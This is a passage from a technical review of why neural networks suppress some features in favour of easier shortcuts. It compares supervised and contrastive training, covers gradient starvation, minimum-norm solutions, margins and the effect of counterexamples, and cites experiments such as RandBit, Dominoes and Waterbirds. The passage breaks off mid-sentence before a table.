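$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

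Here $P(i)$ is the set of other views in the batch with the same class as view $i$. A random code no longer lowers the loss, because it would push images of one class apart, but a shortcut that predicts the class still does, as with cross-entropy. So if the contrastive form of the loss caused suppression, random bits should suppress other features as much here as in SimCLR.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. They used the 20 groups as class labels and treated the original 100 classes as subclasses. They also added one random bit to each image, as in RandBit. Linear classifiers on the frozen representations then had to identify both the class and the subclass:

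| Training | Class accuracy | Subclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 61.10% | 28.13% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 52.32% | 34.11% |
| Both losses together | 63.94% | 35.72% |

Both losses are contrastive, but the labels improved class accuracy by almost nine points. Supervised contrastive training had a subclass accuracy of 26.11% on images without the random bit, so the bit did not obviously harm this method.

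But the labels also lowered subclass accuracy by six points. The labels treat sea and forest as one class, for example, so the loss is lowest when their representations are identical. This is called class collapse, and it can happen without a shortcut. Xue and colleagues tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with the 20 group labels. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and then fell. Accuracy on some subclasses, such as road, rocket and sea, was far above average before it declined, in some cases reaching about 80%. Class accuracy never fell, so the decline was not visible in the labelled task.

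The collapse was only partial. If the representation contained no information about subclasses, even a classifier that always got the class right would have to guess among five subclasses and be correct 20% of the time. The 26.11% is above that limit. In the run with the random bit, class accuracy was 61.10%, so guessing within the class would give a subclass accuracy of about 12%, less than half of the 28.13% that Xue and colleagues measured.

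They also showed that the loss doesn't necessarily cause collapse on new images. They didn't test cross-entropy, so ordinary supervised networks may not lose subclasses in the same way. Cross-entropy networks can show a related effect, neural collapse, in which the representations of each class's training images converge. Xue and colleagues point out that this can occur on the training images without occurring on new ones.

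The joint loss in the table's last row is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \beta L_{\text{supervised}} + (1-\beta)L_{\text{unsupervised}}$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, most of the weight is on the supervised part, which requires features that identify the class, even if they are hard to learn. The random bit can't replace them. The unsupervised part requires features that tell individual images apart, even within a class, which preserves differences between subclasses. The joint loss therefore encourages the network to learn both kinds of feature. On CIFAR-100 without the random bit, it raised subclass accuracy from 26.11% to 41.37%.

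However, the unsupervised figures in the table match those for a network of width 64. At width 128, unsupervised training alone reached a subclass accuracy of 38.51%, above the joint loss's 35.72%, but its class accuracy of 57.40% was still below that of both methods with labels. This agrees with *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021), a theoretical analysis in which adding labels to contrastive training improves classification in the same domain but can hurt transfer to other tasks.

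The random bit says nothing about the class, so these experiments leave out shortcuts to the label. Deng and Yang (2025), in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, tested another combination of supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses on BiasedMNIST, where the background colour predicts the digit. They report accuracy on images where it does not:

| How often colour predicts the digit in training | Ordinary network | Combined loss |
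|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| 99.9% | 11.8% | 74.0% |

The improvement at 99.9% is large, but the combined loss may not account for all of it. Deng and Yang's standard augmentations distort colours and turn some images grey, which weakens this shortcut. They also took the ordinary network's results from an earlier study. The comparison includes no network trained with only one of the two losses. It measures only the final answers, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary network still represented the digit's shape.

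### A shortcut that helps both networks

Shi and colleagues' shortcuts predict the label but can't tell many images apart. A stricter test needs a shortcut that both predicts the label and distinguishes many images. A small change to RandBit would provide one by giving each CIFAR-10 image a 15-bit code, in which four bits encode the class and eleven are random, for 20,480 possible codes. With 1,023 negatives, an encoder that reads only the code can lower the contrastive loss to about 0.05 nats, and a supervised network that reads only the four class bits can lower cross-entropy to zero. Learning what the photograph shows would then reduce either loss little, if at all.

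One could build the control by shuffling the same codes among the images at random, so that the code is just as useful for matching views but no longer predicts the class. Networks would then be trained on both sets with cross-entropy, SimCLR and supervised contrastive loss, using the same encoder and augmentations. Each network would be probed for the object on images with random codes, with untrained networks and networks trained without codes as baselines.

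If only contrastive training suppresses features, the cross-entropy network should represent the object about equally well after training on either set. If it fails to represent the object only when the code predicts the class, then supervised training suppresses features too, and the earlier comparisons missed this because their shortcuts did not predict the label. If probes recover the object but the network's predictions still follow the code, the problem is how the network uses its features. If the labels make the difference, the supervised contrastive network should behave like the cross-entropy network on both sets. If the contrastive form of the loss does, it should fail to represent the object even when the codes are shuffled.

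## Whether the loss or gradient descent causes suppression

An encoder that reads only a 15-bit code can get nearly as low a loss as one that also recognises the photograph, so the loss alone can't explain why training produces the first encoder. The other possible cause is gradient descent, the standard training procedure. It calculates how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight (the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Several groups have tried to separate the two causes mathematically, mostly in models simple enough to solve exactly.

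### Gradients shrink as the network learns an example

Cross-entropy and InfoNCE both make features compete, because the better the network already does on an example, the less that example changes the weights.

This is easiest to see with two classes. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, let the network output a single score $f(x)$, and call $m = y\,f(x)$ the margin, which is positive when the network is right. Cross-entropy and its derivative are then

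$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The size of the derivative is one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class. It scales the gradient of every weight for that example.

| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |

The factor is about 75 times smaller at a margin of 5 than at 0, and it applies to every feature in the image. If colour alone has brought a red triangle to a margin of 5, the signal for learning its shape is also about 75 times smaller.

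Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, derived the matching factor for InfoNCE. For a view $i$ with positive $j$, it is one minus the probability of the positive:

$$q_i = 1-\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

RandBit shows how quickly this factor can shrink. For an encoder that reads only the code, with 1,023 negatives and a low temperature, the average over all views is:

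| Bits in the code | Average gradient factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.015 |

With 15 bits, about 97% of views have a code that no negative shares, and their factor is almost zero. The other 3% usually share their code with one negative and have a factor of about one half. Nearly all the remaining signal for learning what the photographs show comes from this 3%.

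Yeh and colleagues removed the factor by leaving the positive out of the sum in InfoNCE's denominator. With batches of 256 images, this raised SimCLR's probe accuracy on ImageNet from 61.8% to 65.9%. The factor therefore slows learning in ordinary training. But these images had no easy feature planted in them, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the factor prevents suppression.

Other losses have similar factors. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the remaining error. With the hinge loss, which Shah and colleagues used in their proof, the gradient stays at full size until the margin reaches 1 and then drops to zero.

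### How one feature starves another

A small example shows why a shrinking gradient makes features compete. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, colour (±5) and shape (±1), that each give the label perfectly. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent takes very small steps. Shape's contribution to the margin $m$ grows at a rate of $1/(1+e^m)$, and colour's grows 25 times as fast because the rate is proportional to the square of the input.

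| Training time | Shape's contribution without colour | Shape's contribution with colour |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 1.65 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.30 |

Adding colour makes the gradient factor shrink sooner but doesn't change the shape input or its link to the label. If the factor stayed constant, shape's contribution would grow equally fast with or without colour. The loss therefore makes the features compete, and their learning speeds, which depend on the data, the network and the optimiser, determine which one dominates.

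Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer and a class in which every example has a first feature, while only a fraction $\lambda$ also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the probability it gives to an example with only the second feature is then at most

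$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^{-\lambda}}$$

| Share of examples with the second feature | Limit when training stops at 99% | Limit when training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

In terms of odds, the limit is the stopping odds raised to the power $\lambda$. At 99.99%, the stopping odds are 9,999 to 1, so if a tenth of the examples have the second feature, the odds for that feature alone can't exceed about 2.5 to 1. Longer training raises the limit, but very slowly. For the limit to reach 99%, the stopping odds would have to be about $10^{20}$ to 1.

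This theorem explains why a model neglects a rare feature. If every example has both features, $\lambda$ is 1 and the limit is no lower than the stopping probability. Every Trifeature image has both a colour and a shape, so the neglect of shape there needs a different explanation, such as the unequal speeds in the example above.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard network to tell them apart. It classified 100% of the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness had starved all the other features of gradient. But the test measured only the network's classifications, so its hidden layers might still have represented features such as ears and whiskers.

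Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. They studied very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of the weights throughout training. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Pezeshki and colleagues split the network's output on the training set into independent directions and called each direction a feature. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

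$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making feature $i$ stronger weakens the response to feature $j$. Their main theorem covers two features that are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of each. If the first is stronger, it starves the second. The theorem assumes two classes and cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives training a definite end point.

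In the linearised regime, the hidden layers hardly change, so the theorem describes how strongly the output responds to a feature. It can't explain Hermann and Lampinen's finding that, in some layers, training made shape less decodable than it was with random weights. Gradient starvation in this form is therefore compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' view that networks represent features without using them. The theorem's features are also mathematical directions, which need not correspond to properties such as colour or shape.

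Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained on two curved groups of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

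Gradient starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature stays reliable.

### Encoders with equal loss and different features

Starvation describes what happens during training, but even an encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss may not contain every feature. Robinson and colleagues proved that, for any feature, one encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses the feature completely and another distinguishes all its values.

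Their proposition assumes unlimited negatives and features whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when the encoder maps both views of each image to the same point and spreads the images evenly over the sphere. An encoder can meet both requirements by outputting the value of any one feature and ignoring the others.

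The proposition doesn't apply directly to Trifeature, because ten colours can't cover a sphere. It describes the extreme case in which the easy feature takes so many values that it can identify every image. RandBit approaches this case as its code gets longer.

The contrastive loss does require suppression when the encoder compares each image only with negatives of the same colour. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under the same idealised conditions, every optimal encoder then suppresses colour. The red images have to be spread evenly over the whole sphere, and so do the blue ones, so both colours have the same distribution.

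In the Trifeature experiments, lower temperatures and more emphasis on hard negatives similarly improved the encoding of shape and texture at the expense of colour. Here the choice of comparisons causes the suppression, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

### Why small weights can leave out a feature

If several encoders have the same loss, training might favour the one with the smallest weights. Xue and colleagues studied which features such an encoder would keep. Their encoder is linear, with $p$ outputs. Each example combines a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of several background features, and noise. In place of InfoNCE they used the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

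$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Here $x^+$ is another view of the same image and $x^-$ is a random view.

Their first theorem on suppression concerns encoders with too few outputs. Suppose there are four features: two backgrounds with variances of 0.9 and 0.7, fluffiness with 0.8, and species with 0.5. An encoder needs five outputs to represent them all, because a constant, with a value of 1 on the same scale, takes up one. With four outputs, more than one encoder reaches the lowest loss. The minimum-norm encoder, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among them, keeps the four largest values and drops species entirely, but another keeps species.

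This happens because, as in Holstege and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers, a feature that varies little needs a large weight to have much effect on the output. The required squared weight is roughly one divided by the variance, or 2.0 for species and 1.4 for the weaker background.

A larger encoder doesn't always prevent suppression. Xue and colleagues' second theorem covers a case where there are so many background features that each image has its own, and the augmentations slightly alter the class feature but leave the background intact. The minimum-norm encoder then ignores the class feature, however many outputs it has. This resembles RandBit, where the augmentations leave the code intact.

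Xue and colleagues found a similar division between the loss and the size of the weights in supervised contrastive training. Every encoder with the lowest loss gives all training images of a class the same representation, but some of these encoders still separate the subclasses almost perfectly on new images. In such an encoder, the response to the noise in each training image cancels the response to fluffiness. New images have different noise, so the difference in fluffiness reappears in their representations. The minimum-norm encoder doesn't respond to fluffiness at all, so its subclasses collapse on new images too.

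These proofs show which features the minimum-norm encoder contains, but not that gradient descent finds this encoder. Xue and colleagues conjecture that it does. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in supervised contrastive training. In a simulation of their linear model, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45 and later merged within each class. They conjecture that the optimiser's bias toward simple solutions causes this merging.

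A related loss offers some support. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, analysed a linear version of Barlow Twins, a method that makes each output agree between two views while keeping different outputs uncorrelated. If the encoder's weights line up with the main directions shared by the two views, the loss is

$$L=\sum_j (1-\gamma_j s_j^2)^2$$

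where $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly the views share direction $j$ and $s_j$ is the encoder's weight on it. Training from small weights learns the directions one at a time, each after a delay of about

$$t_j = \frac{-\log\!\big(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\big)}{8\gamma_j}$$

With starting weights of 0.01, a direction with $\gamma = 1$ appears at time 1.2 and one with $\gamma = 0.1$ at time 14.4. An encoder with $d$ outputs eventually learns the $d$ strongest directions. Simon and colleagues proved that such encoders are exactly the zero-loss solutions with the smallest weights. They also derived that training from almost any sufficiently small starting weights follows nearly the same path.

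For this model, gradient descent leads to the minimum norm. Simon and colleagues also saw stepwise learning in deep ResNets trained with SimCLR, but that does not prove Xue and colleagues' conjecture for their loss.

The model also shows that features can compete without gradient starvation. Each term in the Barlow Twins loss depends on only one direction, so learning a strong direction doesn't reduce the gradient for a weak one. The encoder misses the weak direction only if it has too few outputs or training stops too soon. In the colour and shape example, by contrast, the two features share a gradient factor, and learning colour slows the learning of shape.

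### Predictivity and availability

The theorems do not establish what makes one feature easier to learn than another in a real network. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. They argue that feature strength in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory mixes the two.

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data from two hidden values, a core feature that predicts the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicts it less often. They multiplied each value by a scaling factor and spread it over 100 input numbers. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. The comparison matters because the two features are correlated, so even the optimal classifier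 may use the shortcut somewhat.

Networks preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature when the shortcut was sufficiently more available. Linear models showed little of this bias. One hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to create it, and more layers increased it.

For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived when the shortcut has more influence than the core feature. Let $a$ be a feature's scaling factor and $\mu$ the distance of each class's average value from zero, which increases with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

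$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}$$

If the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% needs to be only 1.24 times as available as the core feature, while a shortcut with 60% needs to be about five times as available. The derivation approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples vary little within each class. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but doesn't show that it is large, and the evidence about its size comes from the experiments.

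Linear models showed no bias in Hermann and colleagues' data, but the linear classifier in the earlier example relied mostly on colour because the colour input was larger. The results differ because the loss determines a single classifier only in the first case. In Hermann and colleagues' data, neither feature is perfect and the classes overlap, so cross-entropy has a single best linear classifier, whose predictions do not depend on how the features are scaled. In the earlier example, colour and shape were both perfect, so many combinations of weights classified every example correctly, and which one the model learned depended on the size of the inputs.

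An object's size in an image works like the scaling factor. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive of the class. In Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird or removing colour from the background made the network rely more on the bird. Chen and colleagues' large digit had the same advantage in contrastive training, which suggests that availability affects both kinds of training.

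### Whether large margins are to blame

If one feature determines the label perfectly, a network could ignore the shortcut and still reach zero loss. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that even a linear classifier may still rely on the shortcut. In their data, the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut matches the label 90% of the time but has ten times the scale of the core feature, and each example also contains 298 random noise values.

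The training set had 1,000 examples, and in the test data the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40%. The training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, so unfinished training doesn't explain the gap. The classifier used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

The explanation again involves small weights. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Mathematicians have proved this convergence, but the corresponding step in Xue and colleagues' work is a conjecture.

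A classifier can have a smaller sum of squared weights if it uses the shortcut instead of the core feature. In an example with ten exceptions and 10,000 noise numbers, using only the core feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions reduces the sum to about 0.02, because the shortcut's large scale means it needs only a small weight, and memorising uses thousands of tiny weights. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions are few, the shortcut's scale is large and there is enough noise to memorise. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

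Puli and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears in this setting if the margin is the same on every example. When there are more examples than input dimensions, the only linear classifier with equal margins uses the core feature alone. They therefore attribute the problem to the preference for large margins, and propose losses that penalise margins above a chosen size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are only part of the cause. They also analysed linear networks, but on examples that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut works. For clusters that point in unrelated directions, let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ its average and $\sigma^2$ the variance within each cluster. A network trained with squared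 error learns direction $k$ at a speed proportional to $\lambda_k$ and ends with a weight of size $w_k$:

$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

The following values are for two clusters that contain 90% and 10% of the examples and have averages of length 1:

| Variance within clusters | Speed, common cluster relative to rare | Final weight, common cluster | Final weight, rare cluster |
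|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Learning a feature first and relying on it at the end are therefore separate effects. With little variance, the network learns the common cluster's direction eight times as fast but ends up using both directions almost equally. With more variance, the difference in speed is smaller, but the final preference is much stronger.

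Lim and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs to cross-entropy, as in spectral decoupling. As the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those of squared error, which still favour the common cluster. The preference can therefore persist even when the loss keeps margins small.

This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' proof, in which the core feature fits the labels exactly, so a classifier can give every example the same margin. In Lim and colleagues' data, variation within clusters makes an exact linear fit impossible, and the best compromise gives more weight to the common examples. Without that variation, the final weights in the formula no longer depend on the clusters' shares, and the two results agree. Part of the preference in the 2026 analysis therefore comes from the squared-error objective, whichever optimiser minimises it.

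The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured the availability of a set of labels in a pretrained ResNet-18 by how closely the labels matched the directions that the network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so some match was expected. Their theory also covers only cases where the clusters' averages have similar lengths.

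### What the two kinds of training have in common

The optimiser can affect which features a network uses even when the loss stays the same. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two-layer networks trained with gradient descent and with Adam on artificial clusters. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learned more varied features and a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam also did better on several datasets with shortcuts.

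But the effect depends on the data. Adam didn't help with Pezeshki and colleagues' curved groups of points, and Şirin and colleagues' networks neglected fine texture about equally with Adam and ordinary gradient descent.

Supervised and contrastive training can therefore suppress features for the same reason. The network usually learns the more available feature first, and once that feature is enough to fit most examples, little gradient remains for learning the others. The loss creates this competition, but the network, the data and the optimiser influence the outcome, so neither cross-entropy nor gradient descent fully explains suppression by itself.

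To suppress other features, an easy feature must predict the label in supervised training and distinguish images from one another in contrastive training.

Some causes of suppression are specific to contrastive training. Augmentations may alter the useful feature more than the irrelevant one, the encoder may have too few outputs for all the features that distinguish images, or the negatives may all share a feature. Supervised contrastive training also pushes the encoder to merge subclasses.

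## When supervised networks learn every predictive feature

Supervised networks sometimes learn a hard feature even though an easier one also predicts the label. The most important condition seems to be that the easy feature is occasionally wrong. The outcome also depends on how much harder the other feature is, how noisy each feature is, how much data there is and how long training lasts.

### Dominoes

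Kirichenko and colleagues tested the first two conditions on Dominoes, a set of images that extends Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR design. The top half of every image shows a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half is harder to classify and shows a second digit (seven or nine), a garment (coat or dress) or a CIFAR-10 photograph (car or truck). The bottom half always determines the label, and the top half is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

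They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 epochs on each version, then measured worst-group accuracy in three ways:

- on ordinary test images, where the two halves agree only half the time
- on core-only images, where a black area replaces the top digit
- with a linear probe for the bottom half, trained on the network's representation of images in which the top half predicts nothing.

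As an upper limit, they also trained and tested a network on core-only images.

When the top digit was always right in training, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 0% for all three kinds of bottom half. When it was right 99% or 95% of the time, the networks learned to use the bottom half, and they did better still on core-only images. The core-only test can mislead, though. A network that uses only the top half may treat a black area as a one, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero. The probe avoids this problem:

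| Bottom half | Probe, shortcut always right | Probe, shortcut right 99% or 95% of the time | Probe, network trained only on the top digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second digit | 99% | Near the upper limit | 92.5% |
| Garment | Similar to the last column | Near the upper limit | 92.1% |
| Vehicle | Similar to the last column | Near the upper limit | 61.4% |

The last column, like the untrained network, is a baseline. It comes from a network trained only to tell zeros from ones, yet a new last layer trained on its features separated coats from dresses 92.1% of the time. The probe's high accuracy on garments under a perfect shortcut therefore doesn't show that training on the joined images taught the network anything about garments. The probe clearly beat the baseline only for the second digit.

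The probe largely failed only on the vehicles, where its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A perfect shortcut and a large gap in difficulty together left the vehicles barely decodable, but making the shortcut wrong in one image out of a hundred was enough to make them easier to decode.

### Why one counterexample in a hundred matters

A counterexample is a training example in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Let $q$ be the share of training examples that are counterexamples, and suppose the network has learned the shortcut but nothing about the core feature. Its loss is lowest when it assigns probability $1-q$ to the label the shortcut predicts.

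The gradient factor for cross-entropy, one minus the probability of the correct class, is then $q$ for an ordinary example and $1-q$ for a counterexample. Ordinary examples make up a share $1-q$ of the data, so the two groups contribute equally:

$$\underbrace{(1-q)\cdot q}_{\text{ordinary examples}} \;=\; \underbrace{q\cdot(1-q)}_{\text{counterexamples}}$$

For the shortcut, the two groups' contributions have opposite signs and cancel, so the network's reliance on it stops growing. The core feature predicts the label correctly in both groups, so both contributions strengthen it, and they total $2q(1-q)$. If the shortcut were uninformative, the total at the same stage would be $1/2$, so the shortcut multiplies the gradient for the core feature by $4q(1-q)$. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived this factor in *Complexity Matters* for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut perfectly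 and the rest has learned nothing yet.

| Share of counterexamples | Gradient for the core feature, relative to no shortcut |
|---|---|
| 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0% | Falls towards zero |

When 1% of the examples are counterexamples, learning is about 25 times slower but doesn't stop, and the counterexamples supply half of the remaining gradient. In the purest case of gradient starvation, there are no counterexamples, so nothing limits the network's confidence in the shortcut and the gradient keeps shrinking.

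The calculation assumes that the network can't memorise the counterexamples, because memorising them would remove their gradient. The network also needs enough training time to learn from them. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, 0.5% counterexamples raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining by only about three points. They trained that network for just five epochs, compared with 500 for Dominoes, which may explain the small gain.

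*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves what happens when counterexamples become very rare. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the XOR of two values, and the shortcut is a third value. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and was trained on fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorise them.

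Both features grow geometrically at first, but the shortcut's initial push is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Once the shortcut dominates, most examples have large margins, and the gradient for the XOR becomes exponentially small. If the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples. This happens even when the network has roughly as much data as it would need to learn the XOR alone. The theorem covers a limited training period, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the XOR later.

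For a fixed share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a result for one idealised hidden unit. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $w_0$ the unit's initial weight on the XOR. Once the shortcut has levelled off, the XOR overtakes it after about

$$t^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2\eta\, q(1-q)\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma=\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

steps. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $w_0 = 0.01$, that is about 250 steps for 10% counterexamples, 1,200 for 1% and 8,100 for 0.1%. Whole networks can take longer. In one simulation with 10% counterexamples, the shortcut still suppressed the XOR at the end of the run. With a larger share, several hidden units picked up the XOR after about 500 steps.

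### Which feature was the label

In Hermann and Lampinen's sweep, a correlated Trifeature property usually stayed at or below its untrained level. This seems to contradict the Dominoes results, where the network represented the harder feature well whenever the correlation was imperfect.

The two experiments tested different features. In the sweep in *What shapes feature representations?*, the suppressed feature was the one that was sometimes wrong. In Dominoes, the top digit was sometimes wrong, and the probe tested for the other feature, which was always right. The always-right feature in the sweep was the label itself, which became more decodable at every correlation that Hermann and Lampinen tested.

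The results are therefore consistent. Counterexamples create a gradient only for the feature that classifies them correctly, so an imperfect correlation helps a network learn the more reliable feature but doesn't ensure that it learns both.

In Hermann and Lampinen's bit-string task, networks preferred an easy feature to a more reliable XOR feature, which is harder to reconcile with the Dominoes results. Both features in the bit-string task were noisy, and the training set was small.

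### Noise in the core feature

The core feature in Dominoes always predicts the label correctly, but in real data it often doesn't, because people mislabel images or because the feature doesn't fully determine the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied how this noise affects last-layer retraining. They analysed a two-layer linear network trained with squared error on unlimited data. In their model, the label equals the core feature plus noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the shortcut equals the label plus noise with variance $\sigma_s^2$. In the test data, the shortcut is pure noise.

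The training loss is lowest when the network mixes the two features and gives the core feature a share of

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

If the core noise has variance 1 and the shortcut noise has variance 4, the core feature's share of the mixture is 0.8. If the variances are swapped, its share is 0.2, and a new last layer has to multiply the mixture by about five to recover the core feature's full strength, which also amplifies the shortcut's noise.

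Ye and colleagues proved that this matters even after long training. When the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise, the error after retraining is at most $1+\sigma_c^2/\sigma_s^2$ times the lowest possible error, plus a term that vanishes as training time grows. This factor is 1.25 in the first example. When the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound instead. In the second example, this bound can reach three times the lowest possible error, depending on the data and the learned weights.

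They tested the idea on pretrained ResNets. In their version of Dominoes, the core feature was a CIFAR-10 photograph and the shortcut was a digit, and each feature had a noise level between 0% and 20%. They trained one new last layer on the original ImageNet features and another on the features after training on the biased data, then compared the two. Training on the biased data raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points when the core feature was less noisy than the shortcut, but could lower it by as much as 12 points when the core feature was noisier. Both last layers learned from equally noisy labels, so the drop in accuracy must come from the features.

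On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, biased training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were clean. It lowered that accuracy when 6% of the labels were wrong, and by 5.5 points when 10% were wrong. On a version of CelebA with 6% shortcut noise, however, biased training still helped slightly when 10% of the labels were wrong. The exact threshold from the linear theory therefore doesn't hold on every real dataset, although the benefit shrank on both datasets as more of the labels were wrong.

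*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a related theorem about early training. Suppose few training examples contradict the shortcut, and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature, meaning that it varies much less relative to its strength. Then the network's early output depends almost entirely on the shortcut, even though the core feature predicts the label better.

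The theory explains little about what a network learns when two features both predict the label perfectly, because neither feature has any noise. The result must then depend on how difficult the features are, as it did for the vehicles in Dominoes.

### Enough data to pay for a harder feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine difficulty, reliability and the amount of data in one formula. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images that the person already has. You can first send a rule for predicting the labels and then correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

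$$\text{cost} = L + N\,b$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $b$ is the average number of bits per image needed to correct it. Marty and colleagues propose that a network relies on the feature with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 50 bits and is right 75% of the time, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and is always right. (The rule lengths are invented.) Correcting the colour rule costs 0.81 bits per image. For 1,000 images, colour costs 861 bits in total and shape costs 2,000, so colour is cheaper. For 10,000 images, colour costs about 8,200 bits and shape still costs 2,000. The switch comes at about 2,400 images, and it comes later if colour is more reliable:

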